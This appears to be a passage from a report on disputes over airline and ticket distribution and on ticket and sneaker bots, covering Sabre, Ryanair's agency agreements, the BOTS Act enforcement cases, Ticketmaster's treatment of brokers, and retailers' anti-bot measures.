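Lufthansa accused Sabre of encouraging travel agents to avoid Lufthansa's surcharge by booking through the direct connect and then entering the trip into Sabre, so that Sabre still collected its fee. In February 2019 the Texas Supreme Court rejected Sabre's argument that federal airline law blocked Lufthansa's claim.

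The surcharges gave agencies a reason to adopt New Distribution Capability (NDC), a standard format for messages between airlines and sellers. Farelogix developed the original and donated it in 2012 to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. With older technology, the GDS assembles the offer from the airline's fares and schedules, whereas NDC lets the airline create the offer itself and add a seat, a bag or a price meant for one company's staff. This gives the airline more control over what the agency's customer sees and leaves the GDS less to charge for.

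The GDSs lobbied against NDC between 2011 and 2013 and then gradually joined in. Stark expected airlines to send most NDC offers through a GDS, because agencies wanted to search in one place and get an answer in under a second. In its 2025 results, Sabre reported 42 NDC connections, 15 of them new that year. Use is still low, at about 4 percent of Sabre's air bookings according to an automated earnings summary by VectorShift.

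American also renegotiated who paid whom. Under the wholesale model, the airline pays the agency directly, and the agency pays the GDS a technology fee. American estimated that moving online agencies to this model saved it $66 million a year, compared with $35 million from direct connects, which bypass the GDS.

### Ryanair's approved agencies

Ryanair had no such arrangement with most online travel agencies, and for years it tried to block them. The Italian Competition Authority's *Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined* (2025) describes how the airline later began signing agreements with them.

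In April 2023 Ryanair began requiring customers who had booked through an agency to undergo facial recognition checks. At the end of that year it blocked agencies' bookings, sometimes completely, by refusing payment methods and deleting accounts in bulk. In early 2024 it offered partnership agreements to online travel agencies (OTAs). It still blocked bookings from time to time, and it used the label "pirate OTAs" for agencies that would not sign.

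Ryanair also had reason to want agreements. Its disappearance from agency sites in late 2023 reduced its sales and profits, though not dramatically, according to a Guardian report cited in Alfapress' *Italy fines Ryanair 256 million euros for abusing market dominance!*.

Loveholidays and Kiwi were among the first agencies to sign agreements with Ryanair. The agreements are confidential, but Ryanair has described their main terms. An approved agency shows Ryanair's own prices for flights, seats and bags, without a hidden markup. It also gives Ryanair the customer's real contact and payment details, which Ryanair said Booking.com had not done. In return, the agency gets authorized access, and its customers skip the identity check.

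The Italian authority also found that the agreements restricted agencies from selling Ryanair flights together with other services. This matters because combined trips, such as a Ryanair flight out, another airline's flight back and a hotel, are much of what an agency can offer that Ryanair's own website does not. Traditional agencies' Travel Agent Direct accounts came with similar restrictions.

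In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair €255.8 million for abusing a dominant position. It put Ryanair's share of passengers on routes to and from Italy at 38 to 40 percent. It found that the abuse had lasted from April 2023 until at least April 2025, when Ryanair gave online agencies a version of its booking system to build into their own sites. The authority accepted that this system could restore competition if Ryanair implemented it properly, so it was objecting to how Ryanair had restricted agencies' access and did not demand that the airline let anyone scrape its website.

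Ryanair called the finding of dominance "invented", according to ch-aviation. It also relied on a January 2024 ruling in which a Milan court found Ryanair's direct-sales model justified because it avoided the cost of intermediaries (quoted in Aviation News' *Ryanair says it will 'immediately appeal' €256m fine for 'abusive strategy'*). Ryanair was only just signing its first agreements at the time, so the court can hardly have judged their terms. Ryanair has appealed the fine, according to FTN News' *Ryanair Wins Italy Court Battle Over Covid Flight Fine*, and no decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The court victory in that headline concerned a separate €4.2 million fine over flights canceled during the pandemic.

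### Southwest opens up

Southwest held out longer than most airlines against letting others show its fares. Kiwi answered Southwest's cease-and-desist letters by proposing a business relationship, but Southwest refused (Proskauer, 2021) and then sued. It was more willing to work with business travel agencies. By 2020 it had chosen an airline-owned exchange to convert its data into NDC format, and the exchange built the connection in two weeks.

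Southwest's fares reached leisure sites later, appearing on Google Flights in May 2024 and on Kayak that summer. Expedia began selling Southwest flights in early 2025. By then investors were pressing Southwest to raise its revenue, and it probably needed the extra customers more than it had in 2021. Google Flights lets travelers compare fares but sends them to Southwest's own site to buy, so Southwest keeps the customer relationship that it had accused Kiwi of taking. Selling through Expedia was a bigger concession because Expedia handles the sale itself.

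### The terms that keep coming back

Price display has caused disputes in every period. Regulators stopped airline-owned booking systems from favoring their owners, Sabre's contracts stopped airlines from offering cheaper fares elsewhere, and Ryanair's agreements stop agencies from hiding markups. All three limit how sellers can influence price comparisons, but not all of them help travelers. A ban on hidden markups makes prices easier to compare, while Sabre's clauses kept airlines from passing on savings from cheaper sales channels.

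Customer data matters more to airlines now than it did when agencies handled changes and refunds themselves. An airline that has a passenger's real email address can warn them of a delay, and can also sell them a bag, a hotel or the next flight. Ryanair presents the term on customer data as consumer protection, and the Booking.com evidence gives that some support, but the term also makes agencies easier to replace.

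Fees depend on who brings the customers. Airlines pay GDSs and, through them, agencies, because they cannot reach many business travelers any other way. Ryanair's brand is strong enough that it can offer access without paying for it. According to ch-aviation, it offered eDreams a free interface if the agency adopted the transparency standards that others had accepted. Bargaining power shifts, however, and Sabre warns investors in its 2025 annual report that airlines may withhold fares during contract talks to push its prices down.

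Audit terms are the hardest part of these agreements for outsiders to observe. The old US rules required reservation systems to give airlines enough detail to check their bills. Ryanair has not published how it checks approved agencies, but it can make test bookings, as it did on Booking.com.

### Who was left without a deal

The companies that did best already had customers to offer the airlines. Booking.com signed with Ryanair after five years in court, and Expedia got Southwest's flights without having to fight for them. Kiwi did less well. It reached a deal with Ryanair, but Southwest obtained a permanent injunction against it.

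eDreams, the main holdout against Ryanair, is a large company and has kept fighting. A Barcelona court ruled for it over Ryanair's "pirate" campaign, according to Ara, though Ryanair could still appeal. The two companies have also given opposite accounts of a set of German rulings. As Travel Weekly reports, Ryanair said the court had faulted eDreams for not disclosing its own fees on seats and bags, while eDreams said the court had penalized Ryanair for leaving banned terms on its website. Both could be right, since there were three rulings.

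Smaller newcomers had less bargaining power. Farelogix once offered agencies a tool that combined GDS fares with direct connects, close to what an AI shopping agent would want to do. In 2009 Sabre and Amadeus canceled the agreements that supplied Farelogix with GDS data, and it had to close that part of its business. Travelport bought another challenger, G2 Switchworks, and shut it down.

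## Did the law against ticket bots work?

Airlines made deals with travel agencies because the agencies brought them passengers. Ticket sellers had no such reason to license bots, which add no sales to a concert that would have sold out anyway. They sued the people who made and ran the bots, and in 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act (BOTS Act). Brokers, who buy tickets in bulk to resell, have kept buying far more than the sellers' limits allow. It is less clear whether their use of bots has fallen, because no one seems to have counted bot purchases the same way before and after the Act.

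### Why cheap tickets attract bots

Artists often charge less than fans would pay, perhaps because they want ordinary fans in the seats or do not want to look greedy. More people then want tickets than there are seats, and anyone who buys one can resell it at a profit. Sellers limit how many tickets each customer may buy, so a broker who wants hundreds needs many accounts and has to use them quickly, and software helps with both.

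The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sued Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), one broker, for example, paid about $81,000 for 772 tickets to a 2023 Coldplay concert, or $105 each. The tickets resold for more than $170,000, or about $220 each.

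That is a gain of $89,000 before costs. Ticketmaster charges brokers 5 to 8 percent of the price to resell through its site. If this broker paid that fee on every ticket, it would have kept about $75,000 to $81,000, or roughly $100 a ticket, before paying for staff, accounts and software. A fan who resold eight tickets at the same profit would have made about $800. The broker would have needed 97 accounts to buy 772 tickets at eight per account.

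Most tickets bring in much less than that. The table compares two profitable concerts with the total purchases of two large brokers, Key Investment Group and REPS & Company. The Key Investment Group figures come from AJC (2025), and the REPS figures come from Giacomazzo (2026), *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*. All the figures are government allegations.

| Purchases | Tickets | Average cost | Average gain | Gain as share of cost |
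|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broker, Coldplay concert, 2023 | 772 | $105 | $115 | 110% |
| Same broker, Chris Stapleton concert, 2023 | 612 | $77 | $69 | 89% |
| Key Investment Group, November 2022 to December 2023 | 379,776 | $150 | $18 | 12% |
| REPS, since 2022 | 18.5 million | $70 | $6.50 | 9% |

The government calls the REPS gain profit, so fees may already have been subtracted from it. The gain averaged $6.50 a ticket, but REPS made about $109 a ticket on one Beyoncé concert and $22 on a Pitbull concert, so it presumably made very little or lost money on many others. At that average, a broker has to buy a great many tickets to make a living.

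### Ticketmaster v. RMG and the Wiseguys prosecution

RMG Technologies sold brokers software that searched Ticketmaster's site and bought tickets automatically. Ticketmaster sued, and in October 2007 Judge Audrey Collins granted a preliminary injunction, even though RMG's customers ran the software. She found that RMG had probably broken Ticketmaster's terms of use itself, since it had used the site while building a tool that the terms prohibited. She also thought RMG was probably liable for helping its customers infringe copyright, because a browser copies each page it displays and the terms did not permit copying by automated programs. RMG's software could also get past the CAPTCHA, a test in which visitors type distorted letters to show that they are human. Ticketmaster later won a judgment of about $18 million.

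Plaintiffs could use this reasoning against any company whose software acts on its customers' instructions, including the maker of an AI agent. The hacking claim was weaker because Ticketmaster had not shown that RMG caused it $5,000 in losses. Ryanair later lost its verdict against Booking.com for the same reason.

In 2010 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men behind a broker called Wiseguy Tickets. According to the indictment, the company had bought about 1.5 million tickets since 2002 and made more than $25 million. Its software posed as thousands of separate customers and answered CAPTCHAs automatically. The defendants argued that they had paid for every ticket and had at most broken a website's terms, but the judge let the case go ahead. Three pleaded guilty and received probation in 2011. Because of the pleas, no appeals court decided whether their conduct was hacking.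 Prosecutors would probably find the charge harder to defend after Van Buren.

### What New York measured

New York outlawed ticket bots in 2010, but Proskauer (2017) notes that the law provided only civil remedies and that brokers kept using bots. Eric Schneiderman, the state's attorney general, investigated for three years. He told the US Senate in a statement that his office had subpoenaed documents and data and taken testimony, so his figures are more reliable than most in this field.

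His January 2016 report, *Obstructed View*, found that brokers had used bots to buy hundreds of thousands of tickets. The brokers marked up prices by 49 percent on average and sometimes by more than 1,000 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bots Used to Mark Up Thousands of Tickets, New York AG Says* (2016). One broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a single minute. The limit was four per customer, according to the ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*.

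Bots were only part of the reason fans missed out. On average, sellers reserved about 46 percent of tickets for the general public, according to Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016). The rest went to industry insiders and to presales for groups such as credit card holders. Even a ban that stopped every bot would have left the general public competing for less than half the tickets.

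The U2 buyer was Prestige Entertainment, which paid New York $3.35 million in a settlement announced in May 2017. By then Schneiderman's office had settled with 15 businesses, the Madison County Courier reported.

Ticketmaster sued Prestige that October, alleging that Prestige had placed more than 313,000 orders through about 9,000 accounts between January 2015 and September 2016. In January 2018 Judge Otis Wright dismissed the hacking claim, ruling that breaking the terms of use was not enough to support it and that Ticketmaster's warning letter had not clearly withdrawn permission to use the site. Ticketmaster rewrote its complaint, and in May he let the claim proceed. Congress had passed the BOTS Act more than a year earlier, but Ticketmaster could not sue under it.

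### What the BOTS Act forbids

The Act makes it illegal to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also bans selling a ticket obtained that way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people and exempts security research.

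The FTC can enforce the Act and seek civil penalties. State attorneys general can also sue under it to stop violations and to win damages or restitution for their residents. Fans, artists and ticket companies cannot sue under it. The Act has no criminal penalties of its own, does not limit resale prices, and does not require sellers to set purchase limits or check that customers obey them. It also applies only to tickets, so it does not cover sneaker bots.

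Under the Act's wording, an AI agent that buys two tickets for its user within the posted limit is not obviously breaking the law. It might be if it defeats a CAPTCHA or jumps a queue, even to buy a single ticket, because those controls can protect the order in which people buy.

### Eight years, one round of cases

The FTC first used the Act in January 2021, against three New York brokers. It alleged that they had bought more than 150,000 tickets using automated software, hidden IP addresses and hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. The Justice Department, which filed the cases, also alleged that they had used bots to get past tests meant to block nonhuman visitors.

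The FTC did not use the Act again until 2025. In March of that year President Trump signed an executive order on ticketing. The agency sued Key Investment Group in August and Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in September. In July 2026 it sued and settled with Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers, and in October the Justice Department sued REPS. Counting the three 2021 brokers separately, the federal government has brought seven cases in ten years, four of them since August 2025.

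Four of the seven have produced penalties, but the brokers paid only a small part because they said they could not afford the rest.

| Broker | Penalty imposed | Sum to be paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert Specials (2021) | $16 million | $1,565,527 | 10% |
| Just In Time Tickets (2021) | $11.2 million | $1,642,659 | 15% |
| Cartisim (2021) | $4.4 million | $499,147 | 11% |
| Elite Events (2026) | $10.7 million | $300,000 | 3% |

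The 2021 brokers owed about $25 for each ticket the FTC said they had bought. Elite is paying about $3 a ticket, which is only part of its penalty. It allegedly bought more than 100,000 tickets and made over $3.5 million by reselling them, Sicurella (2026) reports in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*. The payment is less than a tenth of that profit. Elite's owners, who had boasted about the business in a CBS documentary, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The rest of the penalty becomes due if they lied about their finances.

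Some brokers had settled with states before they were sued. Concert Specials had already paid New York $480,000. A 2021 Justice Department complaint quotes an earlier promise to the state not to use automated software to get past security measures. Taylor Kurth, a defendant in the Key Investment Group case, had signed a similar agreement with Washington State in 2018. These settlements may have deterred others, but they did not reliably stop the brokers who signed them.

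### Does the Act apply to brokers without bots?

Key Investment Group denies using bots. The FTC says the company obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, some under false names and some bought from strangers, and used thousands of credit card numbers and racks of SIM cards that received Ticketmaster's verification codes. A company representative quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* said the company used standard browsers and that Congress had aimed the law at malicious software. The representative argued that, by the FTC's logic, anyone with a second account could be breaking federal law.

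Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case in April 2026. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) points out that the Act applies to "any person" and mentions bots only in its title. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told him they had not meant to limit it to bots. He also rejected the argument that the Act was too vague to enforce against people who bought tickets by hand.

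The company also argued that it had not circumvented anything because Ticketmaster condoned its conduct. Russell replied that the Act applies no matter how strictly a seller enforces its rules, but that what Ticketmaster actually encouraged was a factual question for later. His ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether the company broke the law. He describes a case involving a little over 107,265 tickets, while the FTC's announcement gave a total of 379,776 for the same period.

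His reading of the Act matters because the newer cases involve a lot of human labor. The FTC alleges that Elite hired hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets using false names, virtual credit cards and disguised IP addresses. For one Metallica concert, they used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets, against a limit of six per purchaser. The company offered $400 to $600 a week in its job advertisements.

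According to the complaint described in Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026), REPS also hired buyers in the Philippines and used 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to the Beyoncé concert. Alston (2026) reports in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* that the company is also accused of using bots. If courts limited the Act to bots, a broker could avoid it by hiring enough people.

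### Did Ticketmaster want the brokers gone?

The FTC's case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster suggests that sellers and bot users can have interests in common. Ticketmaster sells new tickets and also runs a resale site. If a broker buys a ticket and resells it there for $220, Ticketmaster collects another $48 to $68 in fees from the broker and the new buyer, at the rates in the FTC's complaint. It collects nothing extra when a fan buys the ticket and goes to the concert.

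The FTC quotes internal documents to argue that the company acted on this incentive. A 2018 Ticketmaster presentation listed five brokers that were breaking its account rules and together had 6,345 accounts and about 246,000 concert tickets. The five included REPS and Key Investment Group, which the government sued seven or eight years later. Executives considered limiting large brokers to eight resale listings per event but decided against it because of the "serious negative economic impact". One wrote that the company turned "a blind eye as a matter of policy".

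Ticketmaster also gave large brokers a program called TradeDesk, which gathered the tickets from all their accounts in one place. In 2018 the average TradeDesk user had about 200 Ticketmaster accounts. The company calculated in early 2020 that enforcing limits on brokers would cost it nearly $220 million a year in resale revenue and over $26 million in operating income. In 2021 it rejected a third-party identity check as "too effective", according to the FTC.

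A Ticketmaster engineer saw little difference between a broker who paid 1,000 students to buy eight tickets each and a scalper who used 1,000 fake accounts. The company called the student scheme legitimate, he wrote, but "from the fan perspective, we end up with one guy reselling 8000 tickets!" The later dispute over whether the BOTS Act covers human buyers raised the same issue.

Ticketmaster says it enforces ticket limits and is not responsible for what brokers do. According to Godoy (2026) in *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*, the company also argued that the Act was meant to help ticket companies and applies only to resellers. But the Act also bans selling tickets obtained by circumvention, and Ticketmaster sells brokers' tickets on its resale site. The internal emails look bad for the company, but the FTC chose which ones to quote, and no court has yet tested them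 at trial.

On September 28, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit against Ticketmaster, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. Ticketmaster said the suit is "misguided and will ultimately fail" (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). In November, the FTC and seven states asked the judge to strike out 10 of the company's 12 defenses. The FTC wants a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants one in October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). Live Nation's proposed settlement with the Justice Department, from March 2026, concerns a separate antitrust case.

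The FTC has cases pending against both Ticketmaster and Key Investment Group. Evidence that Ticketmaster welcomed brokers helps the FTC in the first case, but it also gives Key Investment Group an argument to make to a jury in the second.

### Registered fans and the Taylor Swift sale

Ticketmaster made changes of its own. In 2017 it introduced Verified Fan, in which people register before a sale and Ticketmaster sends purchase codes to those it selects. It also put buyers in an online queue, which reduced the advantage of a fast connection. From 2019 it tied many tickets to a phone app that shows a constantly changing barcode, so a buyer cannot resell a screenshot. The app also helps Ticketmaster see who holds each ticket and steer resale toward its own site.

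The hardest test came in November 2022, when tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale. About 3.5 million people had registered and roughly 1.5 million received codes, but anyone could send requests to the site without one. Billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed it, and Ticketmaster canceled the planned sale to the general public, according to a Reuters report carried by Samaa TV. Live Nation's president, Joe Berchtold, told the Senate two months later that bots had also attacked the servers that checked the codes.

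Registration did not keep brokers out either. The FTC says Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one of Swift's Las Vegas concerts, where the limit was six tickets. That averages 5.6 per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit and looked like an ordinary fan's. Since Ticketmaster had canceled the public sale, many of these tickets were probably bought in sales that required a code.

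Other controls were even weaker. The same company allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts for a Bruce Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit. That averages 5.5 tickets per account, so some individual accounts must have exceeded the limit.

It is hard to tell how many brokers Verified Fan stopped. Ticketmaster knows how many registrations it rejected, but a rejected registration could belong to a broker or an unlucky fan. The Swift sale shows that a system can go down under heavy traffic even if it chooses buyers well, and that checking accounts is much weaker than checking people.

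### Capping the resale price

Several European countries have targeted the profit from resale instead of the use of bots. Ireland has banned resale above the original price for designated events and venues since 2021, and Belgium and Denmark have similar bans. In November 2025 the British government said it would make it illegal to resell a ticket for more than its original cost, including unavoidable fees. It also planned to stop people from reselling more tickets than the original seller allowed them to buy.

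Under a resale cap set at the original price, the Coldplay broker would have lost money after fees on each $105 ticket, whether it had used a bot, fake accounts or a thousand students to buy it. A regulator can also compare a listing with the original price without finding out how the seller got the ticket.

Resale companies object that price caps will push fans to social media and street sellers, where fraud is harder to prevent. This is a serious problem if a cap covers only the large resale sites, because brokers could move their most valuable tickets elsewhere. A cap also leaves tickets underpriced, so fans would still miss out, though more seats would go to people who meant to use them. It is unclear how much these caps have reduced bot purchases.

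Since 2022, EU law has also prohibited traders from reselling tickets they bought by using software to get past purchase limits. Britain made a similar use of software a crime in 2018, but its best-known convictions came under fraud law. In 2020 a court in Leeds sentenced two brokers, Peter Hunter to four years in prison and David Smith to two and a half. Like Wiseguy, they had used bots and multiple identities, but Wiseguy's owners got probation.

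Caps on resale prices have support in the United States as well. Attorney General Schneiderman proposed one for New York in 2016 (Consumerist, *New York Attorney General Calls For Caps On Ticket Resale Prices*, 2016). In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) argued that the FTC could use its existing powers to treat resale above face value as an unfair practice. He estimates that brokers and ticket sites' service charges together add $11 billion a year to US ticket prices, so a cap on resale prices alone would not save the full amount.

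### Did brokers buy less after 2016?

The available figures suggest that buying more tickets than the limits allowed remained common. In its early 2020 analysis, three years after the Act took effect, Ticketmaster estimated that limiting brokers to a few tickets per concert would remove more than five million resale tickets a year, or 55 percent of the concert tickets that brokers listed.

The resale market then grew. Ticketmaster resold 3.8 million concert tickets in 2019 and more than 20 million in 2024, according to the FTC. Brokers' share of spending on Ticketmaster's resale concert tickets rose from 63 percent in early 2022 to 78 percent a year later. Part of the growth probably came from the boom in concerts after the pandemic and from sellers moving from rival sites, so the growth is poor evidence about bots.

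None of these numbers can be compared directly with New York's count from before the Act. Schneiderman counted tickets that brokers bought with bots for events in one state, while Ticketmaster's analysis covered tickets brokers bought above the limit, whether or not they used bots. The REPS total of 18.5 million is far larger than anything in his report, but it covers the whole country and includes purchases that may have been legal. There also seems to be no national count from before 2016, and ticket companies' figures for blocked bots measure attempts, not purchases.

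Brokers may have shifted toward hired buyers because the Act made bots riskier, because bot detection improved, or because they believed, as Key Investment Group argues, that buying by hand was legal. The Act probably contributed only modestly, because for eight years the FTC enforced it only once and then collected little of the money. The suits since 2025 may deter brokers more, but it is too early to see that in the figures.

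The FTC's case against Ticketmaster may eventually produce better numbers. TradeDesk links each broker to its accounts and records how many tickets each account bought, so Ticketmaster should be able to show how often brokers exceeded the limits each year. It would still have to work out which of those purchases bots made.

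## How did retailers respond to sneaker bots?

The BOTS Act covers only event tickets, so shoe brands and shops had to deal with bots themselves. They blocked bots and canceled orders, and for some scarce goods they stopped selling to whoever clicked first. That last change probably did more than blocking, though no company seems to have published figures that would show whether it did. Larger supplies and falling resale prices may have mattered more than either.

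### The trade around a limited release

A limited shoe release, or "drop", attracts resellers for the same reason an underpriced concert does. Adidas made only 40,000 pairs of each Yeezy release, according to *Money, It's Gotta Be the Shoes* (Hunt, 2021).

Resellers share release news and buying advice in private chat groups, known as "cook groups" when their members use bots. BloombergQuint's *You Could Be Competing With Bots to Buy Gifts This Christmas* describes how these groups targeted one retailer's sale in March 2021. About five minutes before the sale opened, their bots began searching the site for the stock numbers of new shoes. The bots then put those shoes in carts and tried to pay with stored card details, many times a second. One user could buy hundreds of pairs, despite a limit of one per customer. Bot users also rely on proxy servers, as Bidder's Edge did after eBay blocked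 it.

Fernandez's *The Battle of the Sneaker Bots* put the price of a bot in 2019 at $200 to $1,500, plus monthly fees of up to $500. By 2021 a bot called Cybersole had about 5,000 users, who paid £300 ($407) for six months. Its founder, Lucas Titus, capped subscriptions because too many users would compete for the same shoes. People who couldn't get a subscription could rent the bot for $10 a day. Nova, a reseller, told Fernandez that developers had realized the money was in selling the software, not in buying shoes.

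Markups vary a lot. The console prices below come from Michael Driscoll, a computer science student who collected sales data from eBay and the resale site StockX and posted the results as driscoll42.

| Product | List price | Resale price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeezy "Sun" | about $250 | $600 | 140% |
| Yeezy Zyon, July 2020 | $220 | over $320 | over 45% |
| PlayStation 5 with disc drive, to January 2021 | $499 | $849 | 70% |
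| PlayStation 5 without disc drive, to January 2021 | $399 | $799 | 100% |

Jenkem (2022) wrote that bot users resell shoes for five to ten times the retail price, but none of these products comes close.

Resellers also keep much less than the markup. The reseller Joe Hebert bought 600 pairs of the Zyon for $132,000 and made $20,000, according to Defector's *Prolific Sneaker Reseller Turns Out To Have A Mom Who's An Executive*. That is $33 a pair, or 15 percent, on a shoe that was reselling for more than $100 above its list price. Resale fees, shipping and a discount for selling quickly presumably accounted for the rest. At $33 a pair, a reseller would recover the price of a six-month Cybersole subscription by selling 13 pairs.

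Many resellers do worse. Fortune (2019) reported that more than half of about 2,600 collectible models on Nice, a Chinese trading app, lost value. Nova knew people who had spent thousands of dollars on bots without ever buying a shoe.

### Why brands were slow to act

A shop earns the same from a pair of shoes whoever buys it, and with bots buying, every pair sells. Fernandez adds that instant sell-outs and high resale prices create excitement about Nike and Adidas.

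Titus thought this made large retailers such as Foot Locker ambivalent about stopping bots. In late October 2020 he noticed that Foot Locker had dropped Akamai, a security company whose bot detector he considered one of the hardest to beat. He concluded that Foot Locker now wanted only to slow bots down. Foot Locker declined to comment on the change, and Titus was guessing at its motives from outside. But the company did have another reason to tolerate resale, since it had invested $100 million in the resale site Goat.

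Nike's incentives were more mixed. Unlike Ticketmaster, it did not collect a fee when someone resold its product on StockX, so it benefited from resale mainly through publicity. It also risked annoying its most loyal customers. Jason Kent of the bot-detection company Cequence told BloombergQuint that Nike's representatives started talking about larger allocations once a retailer showed it could handle a release without trouble. Kent's company has an interest in retailers buying bot protection, but his account suggests that Nike put some pressure on shops.

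### The executive's son

In February 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek revealed that Joe Hebert, the 19-year-old who ran the reselling business West Coast Streetwear, was the son of Ann Hebert, Nike's general manager for North America. He used bots, charged $250 a month for a chat group where he taught his methods, and had a company credit card in his mother's name. She resigned within days. Bhasin and Turner (2021), in *Nike executive leaves the company after report surfaces of her son’s sneaker-reseller*, report that she had told Nike about the business in 2018 and that Nike had found no violation of its policies.

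Nike looked into the matter again after a reporter's inquiry, some months before the story ran. Complex, a sneaker and culture site, examined a recording of a staff meeting in which Heidi O'Neill, a Nike president, said Nike's review had confirmed that Hebert had not "explicitly violated company policies". Nike had decided not to discipline her, although O'Neill thought she had shown poor judgment. After the story was published, the company and Hebert agreed that she should resign. Nike's chief executive, John Donahoe, promised an audit of product launches, clearer rules for employees' families and more work on blocking bots.

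Nike knew for more than two years that the son of Ann Hebert, a senior employee, was reselling shoes, and it acted only after the story became public. That suggests it did not see reselling as a serious problem in itself. The affair is weaker evidence that Nike wanted bots to succeed. Businessweek did not report that Hebert had passed on inside information, and everyone involved denied that she had. Her son's best-documented purchase was of Adidas shoes.

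### Draws in place of queues

Nike originally put online shoppers in a queue when a popular shoe went on sale. In *DevOps at Nike* (Boecker, 2017), a Nike manager recalled that some waited two or three hours, and that anyone who left the page to take a phone call lost their place. Nike then developed lotteries for some releases and kept first-come, first-served lines for others.

A draw removes the bot's speed advantage, but a reseller can still gain by entering many times. Nike responded by limiting each person to one entry and requiring a verified mobile number, according to the *SNKRS Draw Rules and Terms and Conditions* for the app where it sells its most sought-after shoes. Resellers can get round the limit by enlisting friends or buying verified accounts.

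Nike's *Inside SNKRS* reports that bots make up 10 to 50 percent of entries, depending on how popular the shoe is. Nike says it removes most of them but does not give a rate. If half of all entries came from bots and Nike caught 80 percent of those, the bots it missed would make up a sixth of the remaining entries in the draw and win about a sixth of the shoes. In a first-come sale, those same bots could take nearly all the shoes.

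Even if Nike caught every bot, most fans would still lose. In the same example, doing so would raise a fan's chance of winning from 7 percent to 8.4 percent. Doubling the number of shoes instead would raise it to 14 percent.

Slides from an October 2021 Nike meeting, described in Complex's *Nike Shares SNKRS Data, Plans, Concerns in Internal Meeting*, show that the SNKRS app met only 7 percent of demand over the previous year, down from 13 percent. Ron Faris, who ran SNKRS, said that many people blamed bots but that the main problem was too few shoes. He had some reason to play down bots, since keeping them out was partly his job. He also said that users' fairness score for the app was in the mid-20s, against a target of 80.

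Nike's other answer was Exclusive Access, in which it invites selected customers to buy outside the normal release. In summer 2021 it sold 500,000 pairs of a shoe designed with the fashion label Off-White this way. The shoe came in 50 color schemes, an average of 10,000 pairs each, so each version stayed fairly scarce despite the large total. But customers can't tell what they need to do to get invited. Nike says only that it keeps changing the factors, that luck plays a part and that having several accounts may hurt their chances.

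### Canceled orders and restocking fees

Some retailers also tried to catch bots after the sale. In *Doing Our Part to Ensure Customers, Not ‘Grinch Bots,’ Can Buy This*, Walmart's head of information security wrote that the company canceled orders it could trace to bots, though he did not say how many (Geisler, 2020). He wrote that Walmart had also added a control hours before a PlayStation 5 sale in November 2020, which blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half hour, and that legitimate customers had bought the vast majority of its consoles.

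In October 2022 Nike changed its US terms of sale to penalize people who buy shoes to resell them. Complex's *Nike Announces New Penalties for Resellers* notes that Nike could already cancel orders and suspend accounts. The new terms, as quoted by SGB, also allowed it to charge restocking fees, refuse refunds and bar people from its stores. The terms specifically mentioned orders placed by bots.

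The new rules on returns were probably more important than the power to cancel. Sole Retriever, a sneaker news site, reports that resellers were returning large numbers of shoes under Nike's 60-day return policy. A reseller could buy 100 pairs, wait to see how the resale price moved, and return any that were not worth selling. A restocking fee or a refused return makes this riskier. Because Nike decides who counts as a reseller, the rules could also affect an ordinary customer who orders several sizes to find one that fits.

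### Shopify's hour of protection

Smaller sneaker shops often use Shopify, which provides software for online stores. Its bot protection makes buyers pass a CAPTCHA and, by default, stops bots from completing the checkout. According to Shopify's *Protecting your store from selling to bots*, a shop can use the protection for up to 60 minutes per event and apply it to either its whole catalog or up to 50 products.

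DP writes in *How Shopify Stops Sneaker Bots and What it Costs* that the time limit exists because the tests put off ordinary customers. DP writes for SoleSavy, a membership group that helps people buy shoes by hand and so gains when bots fail. SoleSavy also says that several retailers saw clear improvements, including slower sell-outs and fewer cases of one person placing several orders, but it gives no numbers.

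The protection is included only in Shopify's $2,000-a-month plan, while small shops typically paid $29 or $79 a month. For a shop that got and sold 36 pairs of a popular shoe each month, the $2,000 fee would come to about $56 a pair. Few small shops could justify that, and bots could presumably move from protected stores to unprotected ones.

### Invitations for consoles

The PlayStation 5 and the new Xbox went on sale in November 2020 and sold out quickly. Driscoll (2020), in *An analysis of the $82 million eBay Scalping Market*, tracked resales of both consoles and of AMD and Nvidia products, including graphics cards. He estimated that by mid-January 2021, people had resold 10 to 15 percent of all the PlayStation 5s sold in the United States. Resellers on eBay and StockX had made $43.2 million on 157,004 consoles, or about $275 each.

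Not all of these sellers were professionals with bots. Inverse, using Driscoll's data, reported that about 40 percent sold only one or two consoles. A bot detector would not have stopped these sellers, though they may have accounted for only a small share of the consoles.

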